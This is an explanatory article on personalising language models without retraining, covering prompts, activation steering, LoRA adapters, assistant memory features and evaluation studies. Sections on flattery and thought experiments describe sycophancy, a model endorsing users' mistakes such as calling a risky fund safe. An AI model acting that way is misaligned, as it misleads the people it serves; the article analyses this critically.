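# Personalising language models at inference time with prompts and activation steering

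## How a language model can be changed without retraining it

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions and to answer in ways that people prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. Everyone who uses the model then gets the same default behaviour, but a particular user may want blunter answers, letters that sound like her own, or advice that puts safety ahead of cost. Personalisation adjusts the model's default behaviour to suit one person.

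The obvious way to personalise a language model is to train a separate copy for each person, but the models are large. *LoRA* (2021), a paper on cheaper training, called separate copies of a model with 175 billion parameters "prohibitively expensive". Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A small model with 7 billion of them takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a million copies would take 14 petabytes. One shared copy can serve all million people if whatever is specific to each person is small and stored outside the model.

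Two kinds of intervention can change a language model's behaviour while leaving the model frozen, meaning that its trained weights don't change. A prompt intervention changes the model's input text, for instance by adding an instruction or a profile of the user. A representation intervention, also called activation steering, changes the numbers the model computes as it runs.

### One request, step by step

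Suppose a user types "Thank my neighbour for feeding the cat". Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses a lookup table to convert each token into a list of numbers. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the list has 4,096 numbers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the starting value to a definition without context. The word "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

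The layers supply the context. Each has an attention part, which looks back at earlier tokens. From the current token's stream it computes a query, and from every token up to that point a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of that token's value that attention adds to the current stream. In this way the stream at "cat" can take in that a neighbour did the feeding and that the user wants to give thanks. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, the MLP, which works inside one token's stream. It combines what attention has gathered and adds associations from training, such as the city in which a famous bridge stands. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as a sum, where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l:

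hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention's contribution) + (MLP's contribution)

An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a vector added at layer 15 stays in the stream, and layers 16 to 32 compute with it.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. It uses the final token because attention at each position covers only that token and earlier ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole request. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the only possible tokens were "Dear", "Hi" and "Hey", with scores of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software samples one token from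 these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

To change a model's manner, a method must change the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. If the logit of "Hi" rises by 1.5, for example, its probability goes from 24 to 59 per cent, while that of "Dear" falls to 36 per cent. An instruction such as "keep it informal" can cause this shift through attention, which uses the keys and values of the instruction's tokens. Steering can also cause it, by adding numbers directly to the residual stream.

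Experiments show that such an addition can have a sensible effect in trained models, though the arithmetic does not guarantee it. Models appear to represent many properties as directions in the space of activations. Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known example, in which researchers found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Clearly, the direction helped cause this answer and the setting was too high. Beckmann and Queloz also explain that side effects are likely because a model uses more directions in a layer than the layer has numbers, so the directions overlap and a change along one also affects others.

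### Weights, context and activations

Information about a user can be stored in the weights, in the context (the text supplied to the model with a request) or in the activations. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls these parametric, token-level and latent memory. *MAPLE* (2026) illustrates them with a user named Sarah, who prefers code examples to prose explanations. A developer can store that preference as a sentence and put it into the context, where Sarah can read, correct or delete it. Training can instead encode the preference in the weights, where it takes up no room in the prompt but nobody can read it directly. The preference can also be held in the activations of the current conversation, which the system usually discards when the session ends.

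Adding text to the context takes almost no computation in itself, but the model has to process that text whenever it uses it and store keys and values for every token. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each key and each value, the keys and values take up about half a megabyte per token at two bytes a number. A profile of a thousand tokens, which is a few kilobytes on disk, therefore occupies about half a gigabyte of working memory. Many newer models need less because they share keys and values within a layer.

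Information stored in a model's weights takes little compute to use but a lot to add. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, adding it requires further training, which tends to displace what the model learned before. The survey therefore recommends using the weights for bodies of domain knowledge and advises against using them for short personal facts. *Learning to Remember* (2026) adds that changes to the weights last across sessions but are harder to edit safely.

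The distinction between context and activations is less firm than their names suggest. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) points out that text in the context becomes activations as soon as the model reads it. The routes differ in what the operator keeps between sessions, which is text for a prompt and a steering vector for steering. A steering vector is a small file of numbers that software adds to the activations on each run and can stop adding at any moment.

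The operator can therefore easily undo all of a user's personalisation, whether it is stored as text or as a vector. Undoing only part of it is harder with a vector. If Sarah wants one old email to stop counting, the operator can delete it from a stored history, but would have to recompute a vector based on 200 emails from the remaining 199.

### LoRA adapters, the trained alternative

Researchers who test prompts or steering often compare them with a cheap form of training called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer's weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, turns an input x into Wx. Full retraining may alter all d × k entries. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the layer computes

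h = Wx + BAx

The rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 4.19 million numbers, or about 8 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, report the same 4.19 million per user for the private-adapter method they tested. Public adapters are often larger. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, took a census of 7,051 of them and found a median rank of 16 and, for models with 8 billion parameters, a median file size of 160 mebibytes.

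An operator can merge BA into W, which adds no time per token but ties that copy of the model to a single adapter. If BA and W are kept separate, many users' adapters can share one base model and even one batch of requests, but each token requires extra arithmetic. Few groups have tried this at the scale of a population. Among the 62 serving systems that Kliukovkin reviewed, the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and ten systems reported any run with a thousand or more. *User as Engram* (2026) estimates by multiplication, not measurement, that a million users' adapters would take up 14.2 terabytes.

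Sui and colleagues also measured how much different users' private adapters have in common. They took 32 directions from the adapters of one group of users and found that 54 to 68 per cent of other users' adapter updates lay along them, against 0.78 per cent for random directions. They then trained a shared set of components once and fitted only eight numbers for each new user. They project that this method would need 151 megabytes of storage for 1,024 users, where private adapters would need 8.6 gigabytes. The overlap also means that an adapter trained on one person's data can consist largely of what everyone else's adapter contains, so its existence is poor evidence that the model fits that person.

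### What the routes cost on one model

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, tested a LoRA adapter, retrieved text and a steering vector, all on Llama-2-7B-chat. For retrieved text, software finds two of the user's past writings that match the request and adds them to the prompt. The ranges cover four writing tasks.

| Cost | LoRA adapter | Retrieved text | Steering vector |
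|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up time per user | 62–132 s | 0.4–1.2 s | 12–27 s |
| Storage per user | 17 MB | 0.10–0.83 MB | 0.01 MB |
| Time per request | 19–26 s | 8–19 s | 10–16 s |

Steering clearly takes less storage, since one vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes. The time comparison is less certain because the adapter's times include loading it and merging it into the model, a delay that an operator can avoid by keeping adapters separate. Retrieval was faster than steering on two of the four tasks, reviews and scholarly titles, and slower on the other two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the users' histories.

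### Steering as a form of adaptation

Interpretability researchers first altered activations to learn what the activations did. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that this practice, known as steering, now belongs beside fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and prompting as a way of adapting a model. They define adaptation by its result, as "any systematic method that reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements". They compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing where a traveller starts, and steering to deflecting the traveller's path.

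They rate the methods on eight criteria. A plus means that studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus means that studies regularly report a limitation or drawback, and "mixed" means that the evidence is divided, thin or dependent on the task. The steering column covers vectors computed from the difference between a model's activations on contrasting texts.

| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering |
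|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on similar inputs | mixed | + | + | + |
| Generalisation to new settings | mixed | + | + | mixed |
| Specificity (other behaviour stays intact) | mixed | − | mixed | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + |
| Data efficiency | + | − | mixed | + |
| Composability (several changes at once) | + | − | + | mixed |
| Usability | + | − | − | mixed |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + |

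Ostermann and colleagues call these ratings "indicative rather than definitive", and some of the pluses are generous. Steering gets a plus for reliability based on inputs similar to those researchers used to build the vector, and a plus for specificity despite a loss of 2 to 4 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LoRA gets a plus for composability, although the same paper describes combining several adapters cleanly as still challenging. Because the definition of adaptation includes the word "reliably", whether steering toward an individual qualifies depends on experiments with individuals, and good results on general traits such as sentiment are not enough.

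The paper recommends updating the weights when a change should be global and lasting, prompting when it should be quick and exploratory, and steering when it should be local, conditional or temporary. A personal preference doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because it lasts as long as the person holds it but must not affect other users' requests. Stored text and stored vectors both suit personal preferences, because software can attach them to one request and leave them off the next.

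### Four terms from the experiments

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules used to compare different methods. LaMP, which Sui and colleagues used, is a family of benchmarks built from people's past texts. Each task gives a method a user's history and requires it to label or write something new as that user did.

A baseline is the result researchers compare their own with, and the choice of baseline affects how large a gain looks. On LaMP's film-tagging task, Sui and colleagues found that the untouched model chose the right tag 3.2 per cent of the time. Training it on the task without personal information raised this to 47.0 per cent, and adding a private adapter raised it to 61.9 per cent. The adapter seems to add 59 points when compared with the untouched model, but 15 when compared with the task-trained model. The smaller figure is much closer to what the personal data contributed.

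Much personalised writing has no single right answer, so researchers often evaluate it with a judge model, a language model prompted to score another model's outputs or pick the better of two. Judge models are fast and cheap, but they have biases, so researchers need to check their judgements against people's.

A confidence interval shows how much a result might have changed with a different sample. A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. Sui and colleagues computed theirs by bootstrap. They drew users at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and redid the calculation. They did this many times and kept the middle 95 per cent of the results. If an interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. The plus-or-minus figures in their table of scores are the spread over three runs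 of the same experiment, so they don't indicate how well the method would work for other users.

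## What it means to personalise a model, and what can be changed

ChatGPT's settings have a "Personalization" menu, where any user can set the assistant's warmth to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates the setting with a request for job-interview tips. With more warmth, the reply begins "You've got this"; with less, it goes straight to what preparation should include. Despite the menu's name, a user who changes this setting is customising the model, which means moving it toward a trait or setting that anyone could choose.

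Personalising a model means changing it to suit one person, using information about that person. The model's replies must depend on that information, so that someone who differed in the relevant respect would get a different reply. They must also serve the person better than replies that didn't use it. A personalised reply doesn't have to be unique. Two vegetarians can get the same recipe, and it is personalised for both if the model left out the meat because each had told it they don't eat meat.

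Some researchers distinguish customisation from personalisation differently. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) defines customisation as adapting a model to a domain or context, such as medicine, and personalisation as adapting it to one user's feedback. A medical model is customised under either definition, since any hospital could choose it.

The same change to a model can be either customisation or personalisation, depending on how it was chosen. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2024) steered chatbots along shared scales, such as the one from budget to luxury. One version gave users a slider for the steering strength. Another estimated the strength from each user's messages, by scoring how dissatisfied they sounded and which way the user wanted the suggestions to move. If both versions arrive at the same strength, the model's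 activations are identical, but the slider customises the model and the estimate personalises it. A reply based on what a user wrote may still not suit them. Bo and colleagues imagine a low-income user who writes "I want to treat myself!" and gets suggestions for Michelin-starred restaurants she can't afford.

### An invented user

Ruth, an invented user, puts the request in the first sentence of every email and never uses exclamation marks. She dislikes jazz, eats no meat or fish, and chooses security over gain when the two conflict. Each of these facts should change some of the model's replies but not others. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out, context determines which information about a user is relevant.

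| Fact about Ruth | A request it should change | A request it should not change |
|---|---|---|
| Request first, no exclamation marks | Draft an email to my landlord | Translate this letter from my aunt |
| Dislikes jazz | Make a playlist for a long drive | Summarise the history of New Orleans |
| Eats no meat or fish | Suggest a dinner recipe | Explain how salmon migrate |
| Security before gain | Where should I put my savings? | What is 3 per cent of £8,000? |

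### Adapting to a group

Adaptation to a group falls between a setting for anyone and a change for Ruth. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes adaptation to a single user, to a group of users with shared characteristics, and to preferences that the public widely accepts. Group adaptation uses something known about a person, such as her age or country, to infer something else. Some of these inferences are safe. Kirk and colleagues mention legal advice that takes account of the user's jurisdiction, and the law there applies to everyone. But people of the same age and country disagree about religion, money and family, so inferring Ruth's values from her age is a guess.

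*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can serve people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does, so if 70 per cent of people would say yes, it says yes 70 per cent of the time. A steerably pluralistic model follows whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a philosophy, a culture or a value. Personalisation is closest to steerable pluralism, where the specified perspective is one person's. A distributionally pluralistic model is useful for simulating a survey but would be little help to Ruth, because it would still answer no 30 per cent of the time, whatever she thought. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering by broad attributes can stereotype people or flatten the differences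 among them.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this flattening using 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions with no information about the respondent, with a demographic profile (age, education, occupation and so on), or with a conversation written to fit that profile. The study calculated the match, which is the average correlation between the model's answers and the respondent's own, and the pull, which is the share of respondents for whom the model's answers were closer than their own to the typical answers of their demographic group. The answers of another person drawn at random from the same group would be closer than the respondent's about 50 per cent of the time.

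| Model | Match, no profile | Match, profile | Pull, profile | Pull, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

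Profiles improved the match for five models, and in those five the pull was stronger than chance for all six demographic attributes. Zhong and colleagues showed this by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times and recomputing the pull. They conclude that demographic profiles produce stereotyping, "not personalization". But we should expect a high pull from a model that uses a profile well. If the profile gives only age and education, the model's best guess for everyone in a group is the group's typical answer, though it is a mistake to treat that guess as knowledge of the person. A model that always gave the typical answer would have a pull of 100 per cent.

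Conversations weakened the pull toward the group's typical answers in every model, which Zhong and colleagues take as a reason to store a user's history instead of demographic labels. Their data only partly support this. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, matched respondents less well with a conversation than with no information. A language model had generated these conversations from the respondents' profiles, so they couldn't contain anything more about what the respondents valued. Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations, but for these they measured only distance from the group's typical answers, which doesn't show whether the replies came closer to the person's own views.

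Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, argue for starting from the individual instead. They gave models up to 200 statements that a real survey respondent had endorsed and asked which other statements the same person would choose. GPT-4o was right 54.8 per cent of the time with no information about the person, 60.3 per cent with demographics alone and 63.5 per cent with 200 statements. Adding demographics to the statements made no significant difference. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide scored 65.0 per cent, so GPT-4o had not shown much grasp of individuals. The best of the simple statistical methods scored 73.7 per cent by finding the respondents whose answers most resembled the person's and taking a majority vote among them. Other people's data can therefore help to personalise a model if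 the person's own answers determine whose data it uses.

Adapting a model to a group can also be reasonable. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a dataset on values around the world, notes that defaulting to a country's average risks stereotyping, while ignoring national tendencies can erase real cultural differences. If a model has no information about Ruth except where she lives, it can reasonably start from what is common there, but it should abandon that guess once she says otherwise.

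### Style, persona and values

Style is the wording, rhythm, structure and tone of a response, which can change while the content stays the same. Persona is the set of character traits the model presents across many situations. Values are the priorities that decide which considerations take precedence when they conflict. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values and treats values as stable principles that hold from one situation to the next.

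Bluntness can affect both the style and the content of a reply. OpenAI defines a ChatGPT personality as a matter of "style and tone", but its Candid personality is also meant to give "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs". Suppose Ruth shows a model a business plan with no budget. Changing the reply from "You might consider adding a budget" to "There's no budget" changes only the style. But if the default reply praises the plan without mentioning the budget, the blunt reply gives her new information. A readiness to give bad news is part of a model's persona if it shows across many situations. Warmth is also hard to change without changing content. In OpenAI's interview examples, only the less warm reply recommends researching the company.

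A model's cautious investment advice can come from either its persona or its values. One way to tell which is to offer it two funds, one of them both safer and more profitable. A model with Ruth's priorities should recommend that fund without hesitation, because security and gain no longer conflict. A model with a cautious persona will still hedge, and will probably do so on unrelated topics such as hiking and houseplants too. Facts about the user can also make advice more cautious. If Ruth needs her savings in two years for a deposit on a house, even a bold adviser with no special regard for security might steer her away from shares.

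A vegetarian's request for a recipe is harder to classify. Kirk and colleagues distinguish adapting to a user's values, to her communication preferences, and to knowledge about her. Ruth's diet could express a value (she objects to killing animals), a preference in the everyday sense (she dislikes the taste) or a fact (her doctor told her to stop). The model could suggest the same lentil stew in all three cases, so we can't tell from the recipe which of them it has taken into account. We can tell from other requests, where the right answer depends on her reason. If she objects to killing animals, she may not want leather shoes either. If she dislikes the taste, she might accept a little fish sauce, and if she is following her doctor's advice, it may lapse. If the stored profile contains only "eats no meat or fish", the model should treat it as a fact about what to cook and not infer her views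 on shoes.

### Flattery, role play and imitation

A model also adapts to its user when it flatters them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should correct, qualify or resist. If Ruth says she dislikes jazz, the model can accept this because she is the authority on her own tastes, but if she says a fund can't lose money, it should not agree just because she believes it. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) similarly distinguishes adapting how a model communicates from adjusting what it presents as true.

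Flattery can concern personal decisions as well as facts. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) recommends that personal advice take account of a user's self-image and still offer constructive guidance. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not aim to maximise agreement with users' decisions. If Ruth wants to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant, a model that follows her own priorities would advise against it.

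Role play changes who the model appears to be. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role play, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalisation, where it belongs to the user. A user's persona, as the paper uses the term, is her background and past behaviour, which is closer to a user profile. A model that plays a pirate for Ruth is customised rather than personalised, because any user could ask for the same persona.

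Imitating a person's writing is personalisation when that person wants text in their own voice, as Ruth does for the email to her landlord. A good imitation is weaker evidence that a model suits her in other ways. Ruth may write tersely and still like long explanations, and a model that reproduces her punctuation perfectly may be unable to predict what she would choose. Imitation can also serve somebody else, such as a fraudster who uses her old emails to write to her bank.

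### Three thought experiments

A profile can easily improve a model's replies even when it belongs to someone else, because a profile full of past reviews shows the model what a good review looks like, whoever wrote them. Suppose a model's replies to Ruth score 50 out of 100 without a profile, 58 with a stranger's profile and 60 with her own. Her profile adds ten points, but only two of them depend on its being hers. *Less Is Personal* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing what goes into a profile, corrects for this by replacing a user's records with matched records from other people, a form of wrong-user control. It also requires the user's own profile to beat having none. Without that rule, a profile that lowered Ruth's score to 45 would count as a success if a stranger's lowered it to 40.

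Suppose a model agrees with each user's mistakes. Its replies depend heavily on who is asking, and it would stop agreeing with Ruth's mistakes if her profile were swapped for a stranger's. A comparison that counted agreement as success would therefore rate it as highly personalised. But it fails the condition that the change must suit her, because telling someone who wants security that a risky fund is safe doesn't help her. She might well enjoy the reply, so judging whether it suits her requires a standard besides her immediate reaction, such as whether the reply is true or fits the priorities she holds on reflection.

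Finally, a model can suit Ruth by chance. If it writes tersely for everyone and she happens to like terse replies, it isn't personalised, because it would have written the same way had she preferred long ones. With enough users, any default will suit somebody. A default can even do better than an attempt at personalisation. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest match without a profile, and adding a profile lowered it.

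### Evaluation without a user

Researchers usually test a model offline, sending it one question at a time without information about the user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, argue that these tests miss how models behave once they have that information. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their own accounts. They then compared the answers with those the same underlying models gave without any user context. When asked for five companies the user might like, the models without context named Tesla 93 per cent of the time and Patagonia 91 per cent. In the users' accounts, the figures were 35 and 37 per cent.

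Wang and colleagues also ran 514 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with ten simulated users. Giving one model different users' histories or profiles moved its score by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score with each simulated user was lower than any of its scores without context. They therefore recommend adding simulated users to benchmarks and calibrating them against real ones. Calibration matters because simulated profiles tended to produce even more varied recommendations than real accounts did.

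The evidence that context changes answers is convincing, but the size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain. Half of those who began the survey dropped out, and the researchers deliberately chose benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently. Moving from a bare model to a chat application may change the hidden instructions as well as the user. Varied answers also don't necessarily suit the people who receive them. One question was about blood pressure in the neck and the knee, and its correct answer is the same for everyone.

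## How prompts are used to personalise a model

A prompt intervention adds text to the model's context, such as an instruction, a description of a persona, a profile of the user, samples of the user's writing or passages from the user's history. For example, if Ruth types "Draft an email asking my landlord to fix the boiler", software can place any of these texts before her request.

### A direct instruction

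> Put the request in the first sentence. Don't use exclamation marks. Draft an email asking my landlord to fix the boiler.

Ruth can type the first two sentences each time, or save them once and let the software add them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* describes the second option, in which the user writes the text and ChatGPT applies it to every chat.

An instruction can also name a value. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a model with 13 billion parameters continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. One prompt asked only for a short response. The other asked for a short response that "aligns with the value" it named, and they ran it with each of Schwartz's ten basic values in turn. A second model, trained to detect values in text, scored the responses from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.57 with the plain prompt to 0.83 with the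 value named. The detector makes many mistakes, so the scores are rough, but a rise of that size suggests that naming a value affects what the model writes.

### A persona description

> You are an adviser to tenants. You are calm, brisk and exact, and courteous even when the landlord is at fault. Draft an email asking my landlord to fix the boiler.

Developers write most persona descriptions, and users pick one from a list or write their own. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* gives developers several complete examples. The "Professional" one describes a "focused, formal, and exacting" agent whose relationship to the user is "cordial but transactional". It also includes an instruction not to force this personality onto requested emails and other documents. With that instruction, the persona should affect how the model introduces Ruth's email but not the email itself. The tenants'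 adviser description has no such instruction, so the draft might be firmer or mention the landlord's legal duties.

Neither description contains anything about Ruth, so both customise the model unless someone chose them to suit her.

### A written profile

> About the user: Ruth puts the request first in every email and never uses exclamation marks. She dislikes jazz. She doesn't eat meat or fish. She chooses security over gain. Draft an email asking my landlord to fix the boiler.

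A profile states facts, and the model must infer what follows from them. Only the first sentence is relevant to this email. The simplest method is to send the whole profile with every request, but the software can also send only the relevant lines, such as those describing the values at stake in a decision.

Ruth can write the profile herself, or a language model can compile it from her chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older version of Claude's memory that summarised a user's chats every 24 hours and supplied the summary to each new conversation outside a project. OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduces a background process that also revises old entries, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a record of a past trip after July.

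A compiled profile saves the user work but can contain things she never said. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini, which can draw on a user's email. A receipt for heavy metal tickets might lead the model to treat the user as a fan, even though she bought them as a present for her brother.

### Examples of the user's texts

> Here are two emails by Ruth. "Could you send me the signed lease by Friday? The bank wants a copy. Ruth." "Please move my appointment to the 14th. I'm away until the 12th. Ruth." In the same style, draft an email asking my landlord to fix the boiler.

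Few-shot prompting means including examples of the desired output in the prompt. For instance, a user named Ruth who wants the model to write emails in her style could include some she has already written. These emails show habits that she might not think to describe, such as giving one short reason and signing with her first name only. But they don't specify which features to imitate, and the model may copy their content along with their style.

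Ruth wrote the examples for other purposes, so either she or software has to choose which to use. Software can take the most recent ones or, as in the cost comparison by Zhang and colleagues, those most similar to the request.

A product can also turn examples into instructions. According to Anthropic's *Configure and use styles*, a user can upload writing samples, and Claude will generate a "style" with instructions that the user can edit. These instructions take up less space than the samples would, but Claude may not reproduce habits that they leave out.

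### Retrieved history and memories

> From earlier chats: On 3 November Ruth said her boiler had stopped heating water. On 10 November she said her landlord had promised a repair that week. In May she asked which boilers use the least gas. Draft an email asking my landlord to fix the boiler.

The model can now mention the date of the fault and the broken promise, even though Ruth didn't repeat them. A search for "boiler" would probably find the question from May, which is useless here.

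In a common form of retrieval, software converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a model trained to give similar embeddings to passages with similar meanings. It converts each request the same way and compares the request's embedding with the stored ones, often by the cosine of the angle between them. It then pastes the closest passages into the context. The retrieved text therefore changes with each request, unlike an instruction or a full profile.

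The model can also start the search itself through a tool call, which is output that triggers an action in other software and returns the result to the model. Venkatachary describes a user who asks Gemini for restaurants near the hotel on her next trip. The model searches her recent emails for the booking and her past restaurant reservations for her tastes, then uses both to answer. Anthropic states that Claude's searches of past chats appear as tool calls and use retrieval-augmented generation, which means adding retrieved text to a prompt.

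A retrieval system also needs a rule for what to store. Microsoft says its 365 Copilot assistant will save "I prefer Python for all data science tasks" but not a request to write one particular program in Python. Claude's rule depends partly on the subject. By default it doesn't store information about topics such as health or religious belief, so it might save Ruth's diet if she avoids meat because she dislikes the taste, but not if she avoids it on her doctor's advice.

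OpenAI illustrates ChatGPT's memory with a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the user to work out what was compatible, whereas with memory it named the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommended one trigger. OpenAI chose the example to promote the feature, so it shows what memory can add in a favourable case but not how often memory helps this much.

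### Why a sentence matters for some questions only

Ruth's diet should affect a recipe but not advice about savings, and attention makes this possible without changing her profile. If the profile comes before the question, its keys and values are the same whatever she asks. The queries computed from her question do change, and they alter how much each part of the profile contributes.

As a simplified example, suppose Ruth's profile has three sentences, about meat, jazz and security, and each counts as one token in a single attention computation. When Ruth asks for a recipe, the sentence about meat matches the query with a score of 4, and the other two score 1 each. The softmax function converts these scores into shares of attention, giving the sentence about meat 91 per cent and the others 4.5 per cent each. If she asks about savings instead, the sentence about security might score 4 and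 get the 91 per cent.

The model repeats this computation for every token it writes, so a rule against exclamation marks can have little effect in the middle of a sentence and a large one at the end. A real model runs many such computations in each layer, and a large share in one of them doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output.

### Competition, strength and space

Because the shares always add up to 100 per cent, irrelevant text can reduce the influence of relevant text. If the profile gained ten more sentences that each scored 1, the diet sentence's share would fall from 91 to 63 per cent. A single irrelevant sentence that scored 4 would instead cut it to 48 per cent.

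Retrieval by similarity tends to supply preferences that are related to a request but unhelpful for answering it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help her sleep. The preference and the request are both about listening, so the software retrieves the preference and the model may recommend fast tracks. Venkatachary calls a similar fault "tunnel vision" and mentions a coffee lover whose itinerary for Australia consists largely of coffee shops.

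Feng and colleagues tested whether models can recognise an irrelevant preference. They showed each model a request and one preference, told it to consider whether the preference applied, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, should support the answer or should dominate it. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38 per cent, GPT-4.1 28 per cent, GPT-5 12 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 6 per cent.

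Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, and suggest this is because these models attend more strongly to their context. The scores don't fit this conclusion well, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. The test cases were also synthetic, so the error rates may differ with real memories.

Their proposed remedy asks what the user would have said if the preference mattered. For a request q, stored memories m and a possible intention i, it estimates

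P(i | m, q) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

The last term is the probability that someone with these memories has the intention. The term before it is the probability that she would word her request this way if she had that intention. The user who likes a strong rhythm may often want fast music, but she would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping if she wanted it now, so the product of the two terms is small. Feng and colleagues report that the method fixed nearly 80 per cent of a set of bad replies from a commercial assistant.

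Prompts also lack a numerical control over strength. Ruth can ask for "slightly" or "much" blunter replies, but she can't set an amount as she could with the α of a steering vector. Even the same wording can have very different effects for different values. In Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment, the score for self-direction rose from 0.39 to 0.85, while the score for conformity, which had almost as much room to rise, went only from 0.44 to 0.54.

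Instructions take up little space in a prompt, but a user's history can be too long to fit. ChatGPT limits custom instructions to 1,500 or 5,000 characters, depending on the plan, and 5,000 characters of English come to roughly 1,250 tokens. Gemini 3 can read a million tokens at once, but Venkatachary reports that a user's emails and photos often exceed this "by orders of magnitude". The software must therefore leave out most of the history, sometimes including material the user needs. For example, a summary of last month's activities may cover only a fraction of them.

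### What the main products offered in 2026

All four assistants in the table below support written instructions and memory, according to their companies' help pages. The table draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, and pages from Google and Microsoft.

| Product | Instructions the user writes | What memory can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | For all chats | Past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail |
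| Claude | For the whole account or for one project | Topics saved during chats, and searches of past chats on paid plans |
| Gemini | For the whole account | Past chats and, if connected, Gmail, Photos, Search, YouTube and other Google services |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | For the whole account | Preferences and other details from earlier chats |

Deleting a fact from these systems can take several steps, because the fact may be stored in more than one place. If Ruth deletes the chat in which she mentioned her landlord, ChatGPT may still have a saved memory about the landlord. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a fact without deleting the source.

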